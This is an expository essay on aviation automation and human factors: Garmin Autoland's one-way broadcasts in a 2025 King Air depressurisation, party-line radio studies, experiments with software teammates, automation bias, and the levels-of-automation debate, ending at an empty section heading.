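The aircraft was a 1984 Beechcraft King Air B200, a twin-engine turboprop, with two pilots and no passengers. Buffalo River Aviation was flying it from Aspen to Rocky Mountain Metropolitan Airport, near Denver. In a statement reported in AIN's *King Air B200 Lands Safely after Garmin Emergency Autoland Activation* (2025), the operator said the cabin rapidly lost pressure as the aircraft climbed through 23,000 feet. The pilots put on their oxygen masks. The emergency descent mode and Autoland engaged automatically, and the software selected Rocky Mountain Metropolitan, the original destination.

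The pilots decided to leave it on. They were in cloud and ice over mountains and did not know why the pressure had gone. They monitored the system, ready to take over if it malfunctioned.

The synthetic voice announced "pilot incapacitation" on the tower frequency, gave the aircraft's position as two miles south of the airport, and said it would land on runway 30R in 19 minutes. The aircraft then flew a wide circle to the southeast, probably because it still had to lose a lot of height. The controller told another pilot that a King Air with no radio had an emergency, passed on the computer's estimate, and warned that the aircraft would probably stop on the runway. He also tried calling the King Air, saying "if you can hear me, any runway, cleared to land." By the time the aircraft was two miles from landing, he had closed the airport and was making other traffic wait. The King Air landed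 safely at about 2:20 p.m.

One of the King Air's pilots had also spoken on the radio. Ryan Barstad, a pilot who had just taken off from the same airport, told AIN that he heard someone on 121.5 MHz, the emergency frequency, report a loss of cabin pressure, apparently through an oxygen mask. The call may have gone out there because, according to the British notice, Autoland sends anything an occupant says to that frequency. The controller described the aircraft as having no radio, which suggests that he had not heard the call. IFATCA points out that many controllers are not required to monitor the emergency frequency, and that some cannot.

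The account of the crew's decision comes from their employer, which had an interest in making the decision look good, but Barstad's report supports the central point that at least one pilot was conscious and talking. The official statements add little. AvBrief's *Autoland Saves King Air, Everyone Safe, FAA, NTSB Launch Probes (Updated)* quotes the FAA as saying that the pilot had lost communication with controllers and that the agency was investigating. The NTSB was still deciding whether the event met its criteria for an investigation.

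### An inference broadcast as a fact

The operator said that the reports of incapacitation were wrong and came solely from Garmin's automated messages. The system's data indicated that the cabin had lost pressure and that nobody had cancelled the emergency modes, so it was reasonable to suspect that the pilots were unconscious. But the second message includes "pilot incapacitation" whatever activated Autoland, so Autoland broadcast a suspicion as fact. The valve light at Three Mile Island misled operators in much the same way.

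Autoland had activated before while the pilot was still able to fly. IFATCA reports that in September 2024 an object struck a Cirrus jet approaching Austin, Texas, and preliminary data showed that Autoland activated twice, for ten seconds each time. The pilot landed the aircraft himself.

In Colorado the error did little harm in the air, since the controller would have needed to clear the runway anyway, but it caused more confusion on the ground. A local television station reported that the fire department was puzzled when neither man needed treatment, and Denver7's *In a first, plane makes emergency landing at RMMA using automated technology* repeated as fact that the pilot had been incapacitated. The error could matter more in another emergency if the pilots took over and turned away, because a controller who believed they were unconscious would not expect it.

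A more accurate message would be "loss of cabin pressure, pilot condition unknown". The existing wording is short and prompts everyone to prepare for the worst, but controllers can do that without a false statement. The UK CAA already tells them to assume a medical emergency on board whenever Autoland is active.

### Why one-way speech suits an emergency

Without Autoland, an aircraft whose pilot has collapsed may fly on without radio contact until it runs out of fuel. Radar would show controllers its position, but not where it was going to land. Autoland makes a few short broadcasts giving the airport, runway and landing time, which is most of what controllers need to move other aircraft out of the way. Ignoring controllers' instructions also makes the aircraft more predictable. If the software tried to follow them and misheard one, there might be nobody conscious on board to notice.

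The arrangement depends on only one aircraft being under Autoland. If two were heading for the same runway, neither could give way, and the controller could only hope they would arrive far enough apart. In routine traffic, aircraft must be able to slow down, wait, change runway or abandon a landing when told to. The business jet at San Diego followed an instruction to go around, but an aircraft under Autoland would have continued its landing.

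Garmin's spokeswoman told Aerospace America that Autoland was for emergencies only, and that a system for routine automated landings would be "much tougher" to certify.

### European trials with airliners

SOLO, a European research project coordinated by Airbus, is working on what an airliner should do if a single pilot becomes incapacitated. German and Spanish air traffic organisations ran simulations for the project at the end of 2025. IFATCA, which sits on SOLO's advisory board, describes the results.

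In the simulations, the aircraft followed a predictable route for seven minutes after announcing an incapacitation in cruise, or for three if it was already in the busy airspace around its destination. Both are much longer than Autoland's 25 seconds. The German team tested closing the runway to other traffic when the aircraft was 25 nautical miles away, and the Spanish team suggested 50. If the aircraft averaged 200 knots, the runway would close 7.5 or 15 minutes before the landing, a considerable disruption at a busy airport.

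Like Autoland, the planned system waits for a gap on the frequency and then transmits. It still cannot respond if a controller says "say again", the standard request to repeat a message. The project's managers said they had not considered that function because the aircraft would repeat the information several times within a few minutes. The repetition helps only if the controller can wait, or can hear the emergency frequency, where the later messages go.

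The project includes a person at the airline's operations centre who could tell controllers about the aircraft's condition and plans. Controllers in the Spanish trial said they would not support these operations without this person. They also worried that passing messages through a supervisor would be slow and prone to error. They kept a good shared picture of the traffic in the simulations, but IFATCA cautions that the conditions were unrealistically perfect and the controllers knew an incapacitation was coming.

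Nobody has settled who is responsible for separation while the aircraft chooses its own route. *Enabling Novel Collaborative Control Paradigms between Humans and Machines*, a NASA paper by Neogi, Graydon and colleagues presented in May 2025, calls this kind of problem an authority–responsibility mismatch, in which one party has the authority to act but another answers for the result. The controllers' federation does not want its members blamed for a route they did not choose. That is a fair concern, particularly as ICAO has no standard for how these systems should behave and each manufacturer can design its own.

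### Aircraft that follow spoken clearances

An aircraft that listened would have to turn speech into text, work out whether a call was meant for it, check that the instruction made sense, read it back, and ask about anything missing. At LaGuardia, "stop stop stop" came without a call sign, and at Washington, the middle of an instruction never reached the helicopter. Software that handled only clear and complete messages would work poorly in situations like these, where the instruction matters most.

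Merlin Labs, an American company, is developing an automated pilot intended to understand and answer controllers, and has flown test aircraft with supervising pilots on board. Such flights can show that the idea works, but a few successful exchanges cannot show how often the system would misunderstand. At Reliable Robotics, another American developer, a pilot on the ground talks to controllers instead. In November 2023 the company flew a Cessna Caravan with nobody on board while a remote pilot supervised. Controllers can also send some clearances as text by data link, as they already do with many airliners. This avoids mishearing, but text is too slow for an urgent order to turn or stop.

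Neogi and colleagues expect electric aircraft that take off vertically to rely on people to deal with unexpected problems for the foreseeable future. They cite a study of major incidents in which pilots prevented a possible catastrophe. Equipment malfunctioned in 55% of the incidents, and in over 45% of those cases no checklist or procedure covered the malfunction. They also call for more research into what makes communication between people and machines clear, timely and accurate.

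### When the link to the ground pilot fails

A pilot on the ground controls the aircraft over a radio link, which can fail. The aircraft then follows a plan stored on board. It may continue along its route, circle at a chosen point while it tries to reconnect, or return and land. Many remotely piloted aircraft also relay their pilot's voice to air traffic controllers, so the same failure can cut off that conversation, and the pilot then has to telephone the controller.

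In the United States, an unmanned aircraft that has lost its link can set its transponder to 7400. FAA procedures tell the controller to find out the aircraft's lost-link plan and keep other traffic out of its way. As with Autoland, the aircraft takes no instructions, but its operator has worked out the plan in advance, so the controller can look it up or ask the pilot. The code indicates only that the link has failed, which the aircraft can detect for itself, while Autoland's message includes a claim about the pilot's condition.

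## Experiments on what talk contributes: overheard radio and software teammates

Garmin Autoland broadcasts to everyone on a frequency, while a clearance sent as text by data link reaches only one aircraft. Text avoids blocked and misheard calls, but other crews no longer hear what the controller has told that aircraft. Pilots learn a good deal about traffic and weather by overhearing calls on the shared frequency, which they call the *party line*.

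Around 1990, when the FAA was planning to send more clearances as text, researchers at MIT began to measure how much pilots use the party line, the radio calls they overhear. Later, researchers at Arizona State University studied the value of talk by giving two people a software teammate that communicated less well than a person would.

### What pilots said about the party line

Midkiff and Hansman (1992), in *Identification of Important "Party Line" Informational Elements*, analysed radio recordings from 20 flights arriving in Chicago. About 90% of the transmissions contained something another crew might have used. This is an upper limit, because the count included every potentially useful remark, however minor.

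They also surveyed 1,500 American Airlines crew members based at Chicago O'Hare, where Midkiff was a first officer, and 184 replied. The crew members rated each kind of overheard information from 1 to 5 for importance, availability and accuracy. They rated wind shear (a sudden change in the wind) on final approach as the most important, followed by an aircraft still on the landing runway and then an aircraft crossing the runway during takeoff. A runway accident at Los Angeles around the time the survey went out may have influenced the answers.

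Pilots valued the party line as a way of catching controllers' mistakes, rating it 3.9 for importance, but gave it only 3.1 for accuracy.

A second survey covered private, commuter, airline and military pilots. According to *'Party Line' Information Use Studies and Implications for ATC Datalink Communications* (Hansman, Pritchett and Midkiff, 1995), pilots rated overheard information "critical", the highest rating, in 42% of their answers. They gave this rating most often for approach and landing and least often for cruise. Private pilots, however, valued overheard information about equally throughout a flight.

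The surveys show what pilots believe they use. Only 12% of those asked replied to the first survey, and people with strong feelings about the radio were probably more likely to reply.

### What crews noticed, and what they did

To see what pilots did with overheard information, the MIT researchers put seven airline crews in a full-motion simulator at NASA's Ames Research Center in California. Each crew was to fly three legs between Los Angeles, San Francisco and Sacramento, while staff followed a script to play the controllers and other aircraft. The script contained nine events that a crew could learn about by listening to calls meant for others.

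The researchers used video, cockpit conversation and switch positions to judge whether each crew was unaware of the event, aware of it, or had acted on it. Some events have only six results because of a technical problem and a script error. The last column, which was not part of the experiment, covers whether a display of nearby traffic could have supplied the same information.

| Overheard event | Unaware | Aware only | Acted | Could a traffic display show it? |
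|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wind shear reported on final approach | 0 | 0 | 6 | No |
| Long delays given to aircraft holding below | 0 | 1 | 6 | No |
| Turbulence reported ahead | 1 | 1 | 5 | No |
| Aircraft near a taxiway junction does not acknowledge an order to stop | 1 | 4 | 2 | Its movement, if the display covers the ground |
| Previous aircraft slow to leave the landing runway | 0 | 7 | 0 | Its position, if the display covers the ground |
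| Crossing aircraft cannot see the crew's aircraft during the climb | 1 | 6 | 0 | Its position, but not that its pilot is still looking |
| Controller forgets the crew's turn but turns the aircraft behind | 1 | 5 | 0 | The other aircraft's turn, but not the missing instruction |
| Light aircraft heads towards the crew's holding pattern | 5 | 2 | 0 | Yes |
| Tower clears an aircraft to cross the runway during the crew's takeoff | 6 | 0 | 0 | Its movement, if the display covers the ground, but not the clearance |

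Crews made good use of the weather reports and the information about delays. Most decided to divert as soon as they heard the controller tell aircraft below them to expect a 90-minute wait.

In the most worrying result, none of the six crews noticed when the tower cleared another aircraft to cross the runway ahead of them. They had started their takeoff in poor visibility and were busy setting takeoff power. The pilots landing at LaGuardia in 2026 could also hear the controller clear Truck 1 to cross their runway, and this experiment makes it less surprising that this did not save them. Six crews are too few to estimate how often pilots would catch such a call, but enough to show that they can't be relied on to catch it.

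In other cases the crews noticed a problem and waited. All seven crews knew the previous aircraft was slow to leave the runway and discussed abandoning the landing, but none did so until the tower told them to. When the controller "forgot" to turn them towards the airport, five of the six crews knew they were in a line of arriving aircraft, yet none asked about the missing turn.

The researchers thought pilots were reluctant to suggest that a controller, who normally has a fuller picture of the traffic, had made a mistake. A wrong guess about traffic could also be dangerous, while asking permission to avoid turbulence carries little risk. Hansman and colleagues added that the simulator had no TCAS, so the crews could not check what they had overheard against an instrument. This seems a strong explanation for some of the traffic events, because a pilot who has heard half of a conversation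 between other people has good reason to want a second source before turning.

The events are less comparable than they appear in the table, because some actions were much easier than others. Turning on the seat-belt sign counted as acting on a turbulence report. For wind shear, action mostly meant adjusting the planned approach speed and preparing to go around. For a missed turn, the only comparably easy response was to question the controller.

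Midkiff and Hansman concluded that the FAA should be cautious about replacing voice communication near airports. The surveys and the wind-shear result support this conclusion. The runway events support it less strongly, because crews who had the party line missed the crossing aircraft entirely and waited for instructions about the aircraft on the landing runway.

### Voice against text

Overheard information could still help a crew who take no action at first, by preparing them for an instruction. The MIT researchers tested this in the scenario in which another aircraft was slow to leave the runway. On six flights the controller spoke the order to go around, and on six others he sent it as text to crews who had not heard the earlier calls. The crews' aircraft reached its lowest point an average of 6.0 seconds after the controller began speaking, and 8.3 seconds after the chime that announced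 a text. It lost 48 feet with voice and 69 feet with text.

This difference matters in an emergency, but its cause is uncertain because the experiment changed three things at once. The crews had to read the text, they could not hear any urgency in it, and they had not been forewarned. The experiment was also small. By a standard t-test on the published times, a gap this large would appear about 9% of the time if voice and text made no real difference.

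In another experiment, controllers' text transmissions also took longer than comparable spoken ones, by nearly two seconds, but were more accurate. Because text stays on the display, pilots don't have to remember a long clearance or ask the controller to repeat it.

Another advantage of voice in the cockpit is that both pilots hear the same words at the same time. With text, one may act on the other's misreading. *Data Communications Human Factors* (Baker, DiMare and Boehm-Davis, 2013) compared ways of handling this with 18 pairs of airline pilots on a desktop simulator. Measured workload was lowest when one pilot read the message aloud and the other only listened, but the pilots disliked depending on one person's reading. When both read it silently, they missed the spoken coordination. The researchers recommended that both pilots read the message silently, then one read it aloud and the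 other confirm it, much like a readback. This is a sensible compromise, although they had not tested that exact combination.

The party line also has drawbacks. In *Cognitive Streaming Project Report on Work Package 4*, Hoogeboom, Hanson and colleagues (2004) had crews fly simulated approaches to Amsterdam with and without other aircraft on the radio. The crews judged that the background calls impaired their performance by about 25%, though they did not think safety suffered. They took longer over the descent checklist with the calls present. They also missed, queried or misread slightly more of their own calls, but there were too few such cases to test statistically. The background calls did not affect how accurately they followed the flight path.

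The Amsterdam calls were largely irrelevant to the crew, so the trial measured the burden of listening without much of the benefit. The MIT script did almost the reverse by including calls worth hearing. Real frequencies carry both kinds, and pilots have to listen to the irrelevant calls to find the useful ones.

The two pilots may not listen equally to the party line. In the Amsterdam trial, captains said they followed it whether they were flying or handling the radio, but first officers said they followed it only when handling the radio. A designer therefore can't assume that two pilots on a frequency provide two independent chances of catching something.

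### What a traffic display can replace

Airliners were starting to carry TCAS at the time of the first MIT survey, and its display gave pilots some of the traffic information they had been getting from overheard radio calls. Asked whether TCAS could make up for losing the party line, 44 pilots were favourable, 45 neutral and 24 unfavourable. One said he used the display to work out his place in the landing sequence, but the other aircraft disappeared from it when too far above or below him. Another complained that the display showed far too many targets near an airport and drew pilots' eyes away from the window.

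Earlier attempts at a replacement had the same problem. Researchers had tried a cockpit traffic display and copying text messages to every aircraft within a certain distance. Both increased pilots' workload and the time they spent looking down, because they had to sort through the information to find what concerned them.

A traffic display is better than the radio at showing continuously where another aircraft is. Hansman and colleagues reported that, in a study under way in 1995, pilots on closely spaced parallel approaches used one to anticipate possible collisions. A display would also have helped the five MIT crews who never noticed the light aircraft approaching their holding pattern. But a basic traffic display does not show clearances or intentions, and neither did the tower's map at LaGuardia. It also does not show weather, braking conditions on the runway, expected delays or the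 strain in a controller's voice. The three events that crews acted on most often in the MIT simulator all involved information that such a display does not show.

Text messages can restore some of that. In a later desktop experiment, two-pilot crews flew one 40-minute flight by voice, with other aircraft audible, and another by text, with added messages about events affecting their flight. The experimenters found no significant difference in the pilots' awareness or workload, and crews using text asked the controller for information less often. This suggests that well-chosen messages can replace much of what pilots learn from the party line. It does not show that the two are equally good, because a small or simple experiment can easily miss a real difference. Someone also has to decide in advance which events are worth a message, whereas pilots on a shared frequency can pick out something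 nobody thought to send.

### A software pilot joins the team

Most party-line information reaches a crew by accident. Teammates can also share information on purpose. Researchers call it *pushing* when someone offers information unasked and *pulling* when someone asks for it. At Tenerife, the controller pulled information when he asked the KLM crew how many taxiways they had passed, and the Pan Am crew pushed it when they announced that they were still on the runway. Pushing saves time if the sender correctly anticipates what the other person needs, and it also works when that person doesn't know there is anything to ask about.

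Nancy Cooke, Nathan McNeese, Mustafa Demir, Christopher Myers and colleagues used a simulated drone mission at Arizona State University to study how a software teammate changes this. Three team members typed messages to one another while photographing a series of targets:

- The navigator planned the route and knew the speed, altitude and distance limits for each target.
- The pilot flew the drone and agreed on its speed and altitude with the photographer.
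- The photographer adjusted the camera, took the picture and told the others when it was good enough.

None of them had all the information. The pilot needed the navigator's limits to fly correctly and had to keep the drone near the target until the photographer was satisfied.

In an experiment published in 2018, the researchers compared 30 teams that each flew a drone. Ten teams had a software pilot built with ACT-R, a framework for simulating human thinking. Ten had an inexperienced human pilot, and ten had an experienced member of the research staff as pilot. The measures included the overall mission score, how efficiently the team dealt with each target, its situation awareness and the content of its messages.

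Teams with the software pilot matched the all-novice teams on overall score but dealt with targets less efficiently. They also pushed and pulled less information than the all-human teams. Across all teams, pushing was more closely associated with good performance than pulling. The teams with the experienced pilot generally did best, but that pilot had more practice at both flying and coordinating, so their success cannot be attributed to communication alone.

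The association between pushing and performance has a similar weakness. Teams that understand the task well will know what to tell one another and will also take more photographs. To show that pushing itself helps, an experiment would have to make some teams push more than otherwise similar teams.

The software's limited language was part of the problem. In *Teamwork and Communication Methods and Metrics for Human–Autonomy Teaming*, a review for the US Army, Baker, Schaefer and Hill (2019) noted that many such systems still could not communicate naturally. They made two-way communication a research priority.

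### When screens went blank or the pilot misbehaved

In a later Arizona State experiment, researchers introduced faults. Each of the 22 teams had two human participants, who were told that the pilot was AI. In fact, a trained experimenter in another room typed the pilot's messages from a script, so the researchers could control exactly when the pilot failed. Each team flew ten 40-minute missions in two seven-hour sessions, a week or two apart. From the second mission onwards, every mission included one display fault and one fault in the pilot's behaviour.

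The display faults tested whether teammates' messages could replace missing instrument readings. When the photographer's screen stopped showing the drone's status, the pilot still had the figures and could type them to the photographer. The photographer could likewise supply altitude and airspeed when they disappeared from the pilot's screen. In the worst version, the pilot's screen also lost the time, distance and bearing to the target, and the pilot needed help from both teammates.

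In the other faults, the pilot misunderstood something or failed to anticipate what its teammates needed. It might repeat a question someone had already answered, fly on before the photographer had taken the picture, or set the altitude for the wrong target. The two humans had to notice the odd behaviour and send a correction before time ran out.

The researchers sorted the teams into three groups by performance. The table gives the average number of messages of each kind per minute.

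| Performance | Message type | No fault | Display fault | Pilot fault |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| High | Pushing | 1.18 | 1.59 | 2.04 |
| Medium | Pushing | 1.12 | 1.43 | 1.57 |
| Low | Pushing | 0.94 | 1.42 | 1.50 |
| High | Pulling | 0.81 | 1.22 | 1.63 |
| Medium | Pulling | 0.68 | 1.04 | 1.26 |
| Low | Pulling | 0.85 | 1.35 | 1.39 |

All three groups communicated more when something went wrong. The best teams increased their pushing most when the pilot misbehaved, while the weakest teams responded almost the same way to both types of fault. Teams also learned to push more over the missions, though pushing dropped at the start of the second session.

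The best teams also asked more questions during the harder faults, although the researchers had expected good teams to ask fewer, as earlier work with all-human teams suggested. Questions are useful when a teammate is behaving strangely, because nobody can anticipate what it needs until they know what it has misinterpreted. Teams volunteered more information and requested less only when both faults in a mission were of the most severe kind.

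The result may have been partly built into the design, because the number of faults a team overcame helped to decide its group, and a team could overcome a fault only by communicating. The researchers acknowledged some overlap, but replied that either pushing or pulling could have solved every fault. They also found no difference between the groups in the total number of messages, so the best teams did not do better simply by sending more of them.

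That reply leaves a problem with the rates, which the researchers calculated by dividing the number of messages by the time a team spent on each fault. A team that solved a fault faster would get a higher rate for the same number of messages. For example, three messages in two minutes is a rate of 1.5 a minute, and three in a minute and a half is 2.0. The weakest and strongest teams differed by about that much during pilot faults. Some of the difference in pushing could therefore be a result of solving faults faster rather than a cause. The rates also included the pilot's own messages, and one of its scripted faults was to keep asking the same question, which may have raised the pulling rate.

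The participants came from the university and the surrounding area, were 23 on average, and had about an hour of training. Professional crews would know the equipment much better and might recognise a fault sooner, but they might also have firmer expectations of how a pilot behaves and so take longer to believe that the pilot had gone wrong. The researchers pointed out that they had used only a few kinds of fault, that long sessions may have tired people, and that the misbehaving teammate was always the pilot.

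### Spoken messages and silent failures

Typed chat differs from radio in ways that affect all the Arizona State results. Two people can type at once without blocking each other, and a message stays on the screen for anyone who missed it, but people have to look away from their work to read it. The findings may therefore apply better to a Waymo agent answering a question on a screen than to a controller handling a busy runway.

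In his Coventry University doctoral thesis, *Improving Human Autonomy Teaming Efficacy Through a Voice Communication Interface*, Bogg (2022) tested speech in three experiments with a simplified traffic-control simulator. The first compared spoken and written messages from a software agent, the second had people talk to the agent, and the third had the agent give reasons for its advice. Bogg reports that the agent's speech could improve people's performance and decisions, and that giving reasons helped to stop them trusting it too much. Many of the volunteers were his colleagues and fellow researchers, who may have been unusually sympathetic to the project.

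Bogg also paused the simulation and asked people about the situation, a common test of awareness. Their scores were consistently low, even when they were making good decisions. Bogg takes this as a reason to doubt the method and to judge awareness by decisions instead. He may be right, since people can respond correctly to things they cannot recall a moment later. But people who understand little of the situation can also make good decisions if the software gives them good advice. A test in which the software sometimes gives wrong advice would help separate the two explanations.

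Software can also put a team at risk by not warning people when it fails. In *Towards Safe Collaboration Between Autonomous Pilots and Human Crews*, Agbeyibor, Ruia and colleagues had 28 people, most of them young adults, classify ships while an automated pilot flew a simulated surveillance aircraft. One version of the pilot followed a set route, and the person had to steer it away from armed ships. The other avoided them by itself, which reduced damage to the aircraft. But when there were many ships, it occasionally failed to find a safe path and flew into danger without warning, so people who were relying on it to avoid the ships had to notice the problem themselves.

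With many ships on the screen, 70.3% of participants passed a question about the situation when using the simpler pilot, but only 44.4% did when using the one that avoided ships. This gap may not reflect a loss of awareness, because the questions were different. With the simpler pilot, participants had to say how many red targets had appeared, while with the other they had to name the emptiest quarter of the search area, which may have been harder to remember. The silent failure is better evidence of a problem, which the automated pilot could have reduced by briefly announcing that it could not find a safe path.

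Language models can now word such a message easily. The Arizona State researchers wrote that these models were not yet good enough to replace a human teammate, but they relied on work from 2023, and the models have improved greatly since. Fluent language would remove one of the ACT-R pilot's main handicaps, but a software teammate would still have to detect that its plan had failed and work out which teammates didn't know.

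## Experiments on reliance when automated advice and instruments disagree

Automation bias can lead people who rely on an automated adviser into two kinds of error. In an *omission error*, they miss an event because the automation did not flag it. In a *commission error*, they follow the automation's advice without checking other instruments, or even though those instruments contradict it. The board operator at Texas City came close to an omission error when he took an alarm's silence as evidence that the liquid level had dropped.

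In the 1990s, psychologists began to measure both errors by making an automated adviser fail on purpose while the other instruments stayed correct.

### A false engine fire

In *Automation bias*, Mosier, Skitka and colleagues tested pilots who were used to computerised cockpits. They flew from Los Angeles to San Francisco in a simulator with displays much like a Boeing 747-400's. During the flight, the crew-alerting system falsely announced an engine fire. While preparing for the flight, the pilots had heard a reminder that five other indicators could help them confirm a fire.

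Aviation Today's *Safety in Avionics* (2000) reports that virtually all of the pilots shut down an engine in response to a fire alert. Yet in a questionnaire afterwards, the same pilots answered that the alert alone was not enough to diagnose a fire, and that without other signs it would be safer to leave the engine running.

In a separate study described by Aviation Today, 75% of crews with an automatic checklist shut down an engine, compared with 25% of crews with a paper one. This comparison is useful because the false-fire trial had no group without the automation, and some pilots will shut down an engine on thin evidence whatever equipment they have.

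### Eighty students and an unreliable aid

Skitka's report to NASA, *Automation*, describes an experiment in which eighty students used a joystick to keep a symbol on a moving target. They also had to press buttons when their aircraft passed points on a map or when gauges entered a red zone. Half had an automated aid that announced these events and recommended a response, and half had no aid. The students with the aid knew that it could be wrong and that the gauges and map were always right.

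The aid gave correct advice on 88 of the 100 events, no advice on six, and advice that the gauges or map contradicted on the other six.

| Average result | With the aid | Without the aid |
|---|---|---|
| Unprompted events missed, out of 6 | 2.44 | 0.18 |
| False prompts followed, out of 6 | 3.92 | Not applicable |
| Correct responses to the other 88 events | 83.03 | 71.85 |
| Correct responses to all 100 events | 88.67 | 83.68 |

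Students with the aid missed 41% of the unprompted events, while those without it missed 3% of the same events. Students with the aid also followed 65% of the false prompts. Nearly a quarter of them followed all six, and only one followed none.

The aid still improved the overall score. Skitka, Mosier and Burdick (1999), in *Does automation bias decision-making?*, summarise the experiment by saying that people without the aid did better, which is true only of the events on which it failed. The table implies that the aid added about 11 correct responses on the ordinary events and cost about six on the other 12. If a mistake on one of those 12 events were nearly twice as costly as an ordinary mistake, the benefit would disappear. In an aircraft it could easily be far more costly than that. (The sums are rough, because the researchers counted any response to an unprompted event, even a wrong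 one, as noticing it.)

Excessive trust in the aid doesn't fully explain the errors, since the students thought it flagged about 81% of events when it actually flagged 94%. Those who felt it had taken over responsibility for the monitoring made more errors of both kinds, so people can underestimate an aid's reliability and still leave the monitoring to it.

### What reduced the errors

In a second experiment, Skitka's team tried several remedies on 144 students, 48 working alone and the rest in pairs. On average they missed 1.85 of six unprompted events and followed 3.25 of six false prompts. Adding a second crew member did not significantly change either figure, although both people were responsible for monitoring. The second person also had to solve multiplication problems, which stood in for a copilot's other duties, so the experiment did not test the effect of adding someone who only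 monitored.

Neither adding the word "Verify" to each of the aid's messages nor telling people during training that they must verify its instructions helped. Explaining the two errors beforehand, and how people come to make them, was the only remedy that worked. Students with this training followed 2.59 false prompts, compared with 3.84 after the ordinary training, but they missed just as many unprompted events.

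This pattern makes some sense. A well-trained person can question a false prompt when it appears, but when the automation misses an event there is no prompt, so they will notice the event only if they are already looking at the gauge.

### Failing to look, or looking and discounting

A person may follow a computer's false prompt because they never checked the gauges, or because they checked them and believed the computer anyway. Skitka tried to distinguish these explanations by giving students written scenarios in which they could not overlook the conflict between the prompt and the gauges.

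In one experiment, 70 students imagined flying a twin-engined airliner after a loud bang. The computer reported a fire in engine 1, but the gauges showed that engine 1 was normal and engine 2 was failing. The students first had to state correctly what each source recommended. They then made 18 choices about which engine to shut down, each time with different figures for the reliability of the computer and the gauges.

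Participants showed no overall preference for the computer. Most followed whichever source had the higher stated reliability, and when the two were equal, they split about evenly. Skitka concluded that the earlier commission errors had come mainly from participants not looking at the instruments.

In two further scenarios, about a car and a nuclear plant, participants again showed no general preference for the computer, but they did prefer action. Students tended to shut down the reactor whichever source recommended it, especially if waiting might release radioactivity. Drivers tended to stop the car if they were in a safe neighbourhood. This makes the experiment with the 80 students harder to interpret, because its false prompts generally called for action while the gauges implied doing nothing or taking a different action. Some of the commission errors may have come from a readiness to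 act, which would also have misled people if a gauge had falsely called for action.

The scenarios were also much easier than working in a cockpit, because the students had no aircraft to fly and did not have to search for the second reading. Later experiments suggest that not looking at contradictory information is only part of the explanation. People sometimes see it and discount it, and sometimes they look straight at it without taking it in.

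### Levels of automation

A system that only recommends an action leaves a person more to do than one that carries it out. In *Out-of-the-loop performance problem and level of control in automation*, Mica Endsley and Esin Kiris (1995) studied how this difference affects situation awareness. They automated a navigation task with an expert system, software that applies programmed rules, and varied how much control people kept. When the system failed, people with poorer situation awareness took longer to make decisions on their own. Keeping more control reduced the loss of awareness.

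Endsley and Kiris thought the most likely cause was a shift from active to passive processing. Someone watching a computer work out a route can see the facts without connecting them, as they would have to if they worked it out themselves. In a later talk, Endsley listed other causes, including fading skills and changes in the feedback to operators. Her examples include the Airbus A320 that crashed near Strasbourg in 1992, possibly because the crew had set a descent of 3,300 feet per minute when they meant an angle of 3.3 degrees.

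A lot also depends on what people do with the attention that automation frees. A review of driving research, *Effects of adaptive cruise control and highly automated driving* (2014), found that drivers who took up other tasks were less aware of the situation than people driving manually. For partly automated cars, *Effect of Partially Automated Driving on Mental Workload, Visual Behavior and Engagement* (Vasta and Biondi, 2025) describes earlier results as mixed, with some studies finding a marked increase in glances away from the road.

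### The 2014 meta-analysis

In 2014, Linda Onnasch and colleagues combined 18 experiments to see whether these results formed a pattern. They ranked the automation in each experiment by how much it did, using four stages: gathering information, analysing it, choosing an action and carrying it out. A TCAS traffic advisory belongs to the first stage, a resolution advisory belongs to the third, and the Airbus autopilot that flies the resolution advisory belongs to the fourth.

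For each experiment, a rank correlation was calculated between the amount of automation and the measured result. It runs from −1 to +1, and a positive value means that the result rose as automation increased.

| Measure | Average correlation | Probability of a result at least this strong by chance |
|---|---|---|
| Performance while the automation worked | +0.51 | 0.05% |
| Performance after it stopped and people took over | −0.34 | 3.1% |
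| Workload | −0.24 | 5.6% |
| Situation awareness | −0.29 | 4.9% |

More automation was associated with better routine performance but worse recovery when the automation failed. Researchers call this the lumberjack effect, because taller trees fall further. Recovery seemed most likely to suffer when the automation chose actions as well as analysing information.

The evidence for the benefit is much stronger than the evidence for the harm. The result for situation awareness only just passes the usual 5% threshold, and the tests were one-tailed, so they could detect an effect only in the predicted direction. The method also scored differences by whether they were statistically significant, not by their size, so an experiment comparing two systems could score a perfect 1 for a modest difference.

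The second row describes automation that has stopped, so that people have to do the work by hand. In the case of the pilots with the false fire warning, the automation was still running but gave them bad advice. People usually notice when automation stops, but bad advice can look exactly like good advice, so evidence about one kind of failure may not apply to the other.

### The challenge from a nuclear simulator

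Jamieson and Skraaning argue in *Levels of automation in human factors models for automation design* that the trade-off may not apply to complex professional work. Only four of the 18 experiments used anyone other than students, and one of those gave military personnel a task outside their expertise. The four had conflicting results. More automation was associated with better routine performance among airline pilots, no difference among air traffic controllers, and worse performance in one of the military studies.

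Researchers compared four levels of automation for a nuclear plant's procedures in an experiment where licensed operators worked through complex scenarios in a full-scale control-room simulator. In early results, more automation had no clear effect on performance or workload, but the operators' situation awareness improved by a large amount.

This is a serious problem for anyone using the meta-analysis to design a control room. Skilled operators may follow an automated procedure closely because they understand what each step should do to the plant. Automation could then leave them more time to watch the whole plant. A student with an hour's training would understand much less about how the steps affect the plant.

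But the early results include no figure for how well the operators performed after the automation failed. Of the four non-student experiments, only the one with controllers has such a figure in the meta-analysis, and it shows no effect. Jamieson and Skraaning have given good reason to doubt that automation always reduces professionals' awareness, but they have not shown that professionals recover equally well from a failure. Onnasch and colleagues also cite Nadine Sarter and Beth Schroeder's experiment with airline pilots as support for the full trade-off, including worse performance when the automation was wrong.

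Jamieson and Skraaning also question whether "levels" are a useful idea for designers. They quote an FAA working group's finding that several airlines had dropped rigid rules about levels of automation, because pilots can combine the autopilot, automatic throttle and other features in ways that do not form a single scale.

David Kaber, whose paper they were answering, wanted to keep the approach and make its levels more precise. Wickens also defended the approach in *Automation Stages & Levels, 20 Years After* (2017), arguing that researchers could address some of Kaber's concerns by simplifying parts of the trade-off model and elaborating others. Many researchers still treat the matter as settled. Johnson (2025), for example, cites the 2014 analysis as showing "clear trade-offs".

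An experiment to decide between the two sides would need licensed operators or pilots, a realistic simulator and at least three degrees of automation. The automation would have to work reliably for a long time and then fail unexpectedly, stopping for some crews and continuing with wrong advice for others. If the trade-off is real, crews with more automation should notice the failure later and recover less well. Jamieson and Skraaning would expect no such consistent pattern.

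The experiment would be hard to run because each crew can experience a first failure only once, and a failure changes people's behaviour more than a run of good performance does. It would therefore need many crews, and licensed operators are scarce and expensive. A small study that found no difference would do little to settle the disagreement.

### Why an accurate alarm can be mostly wrong

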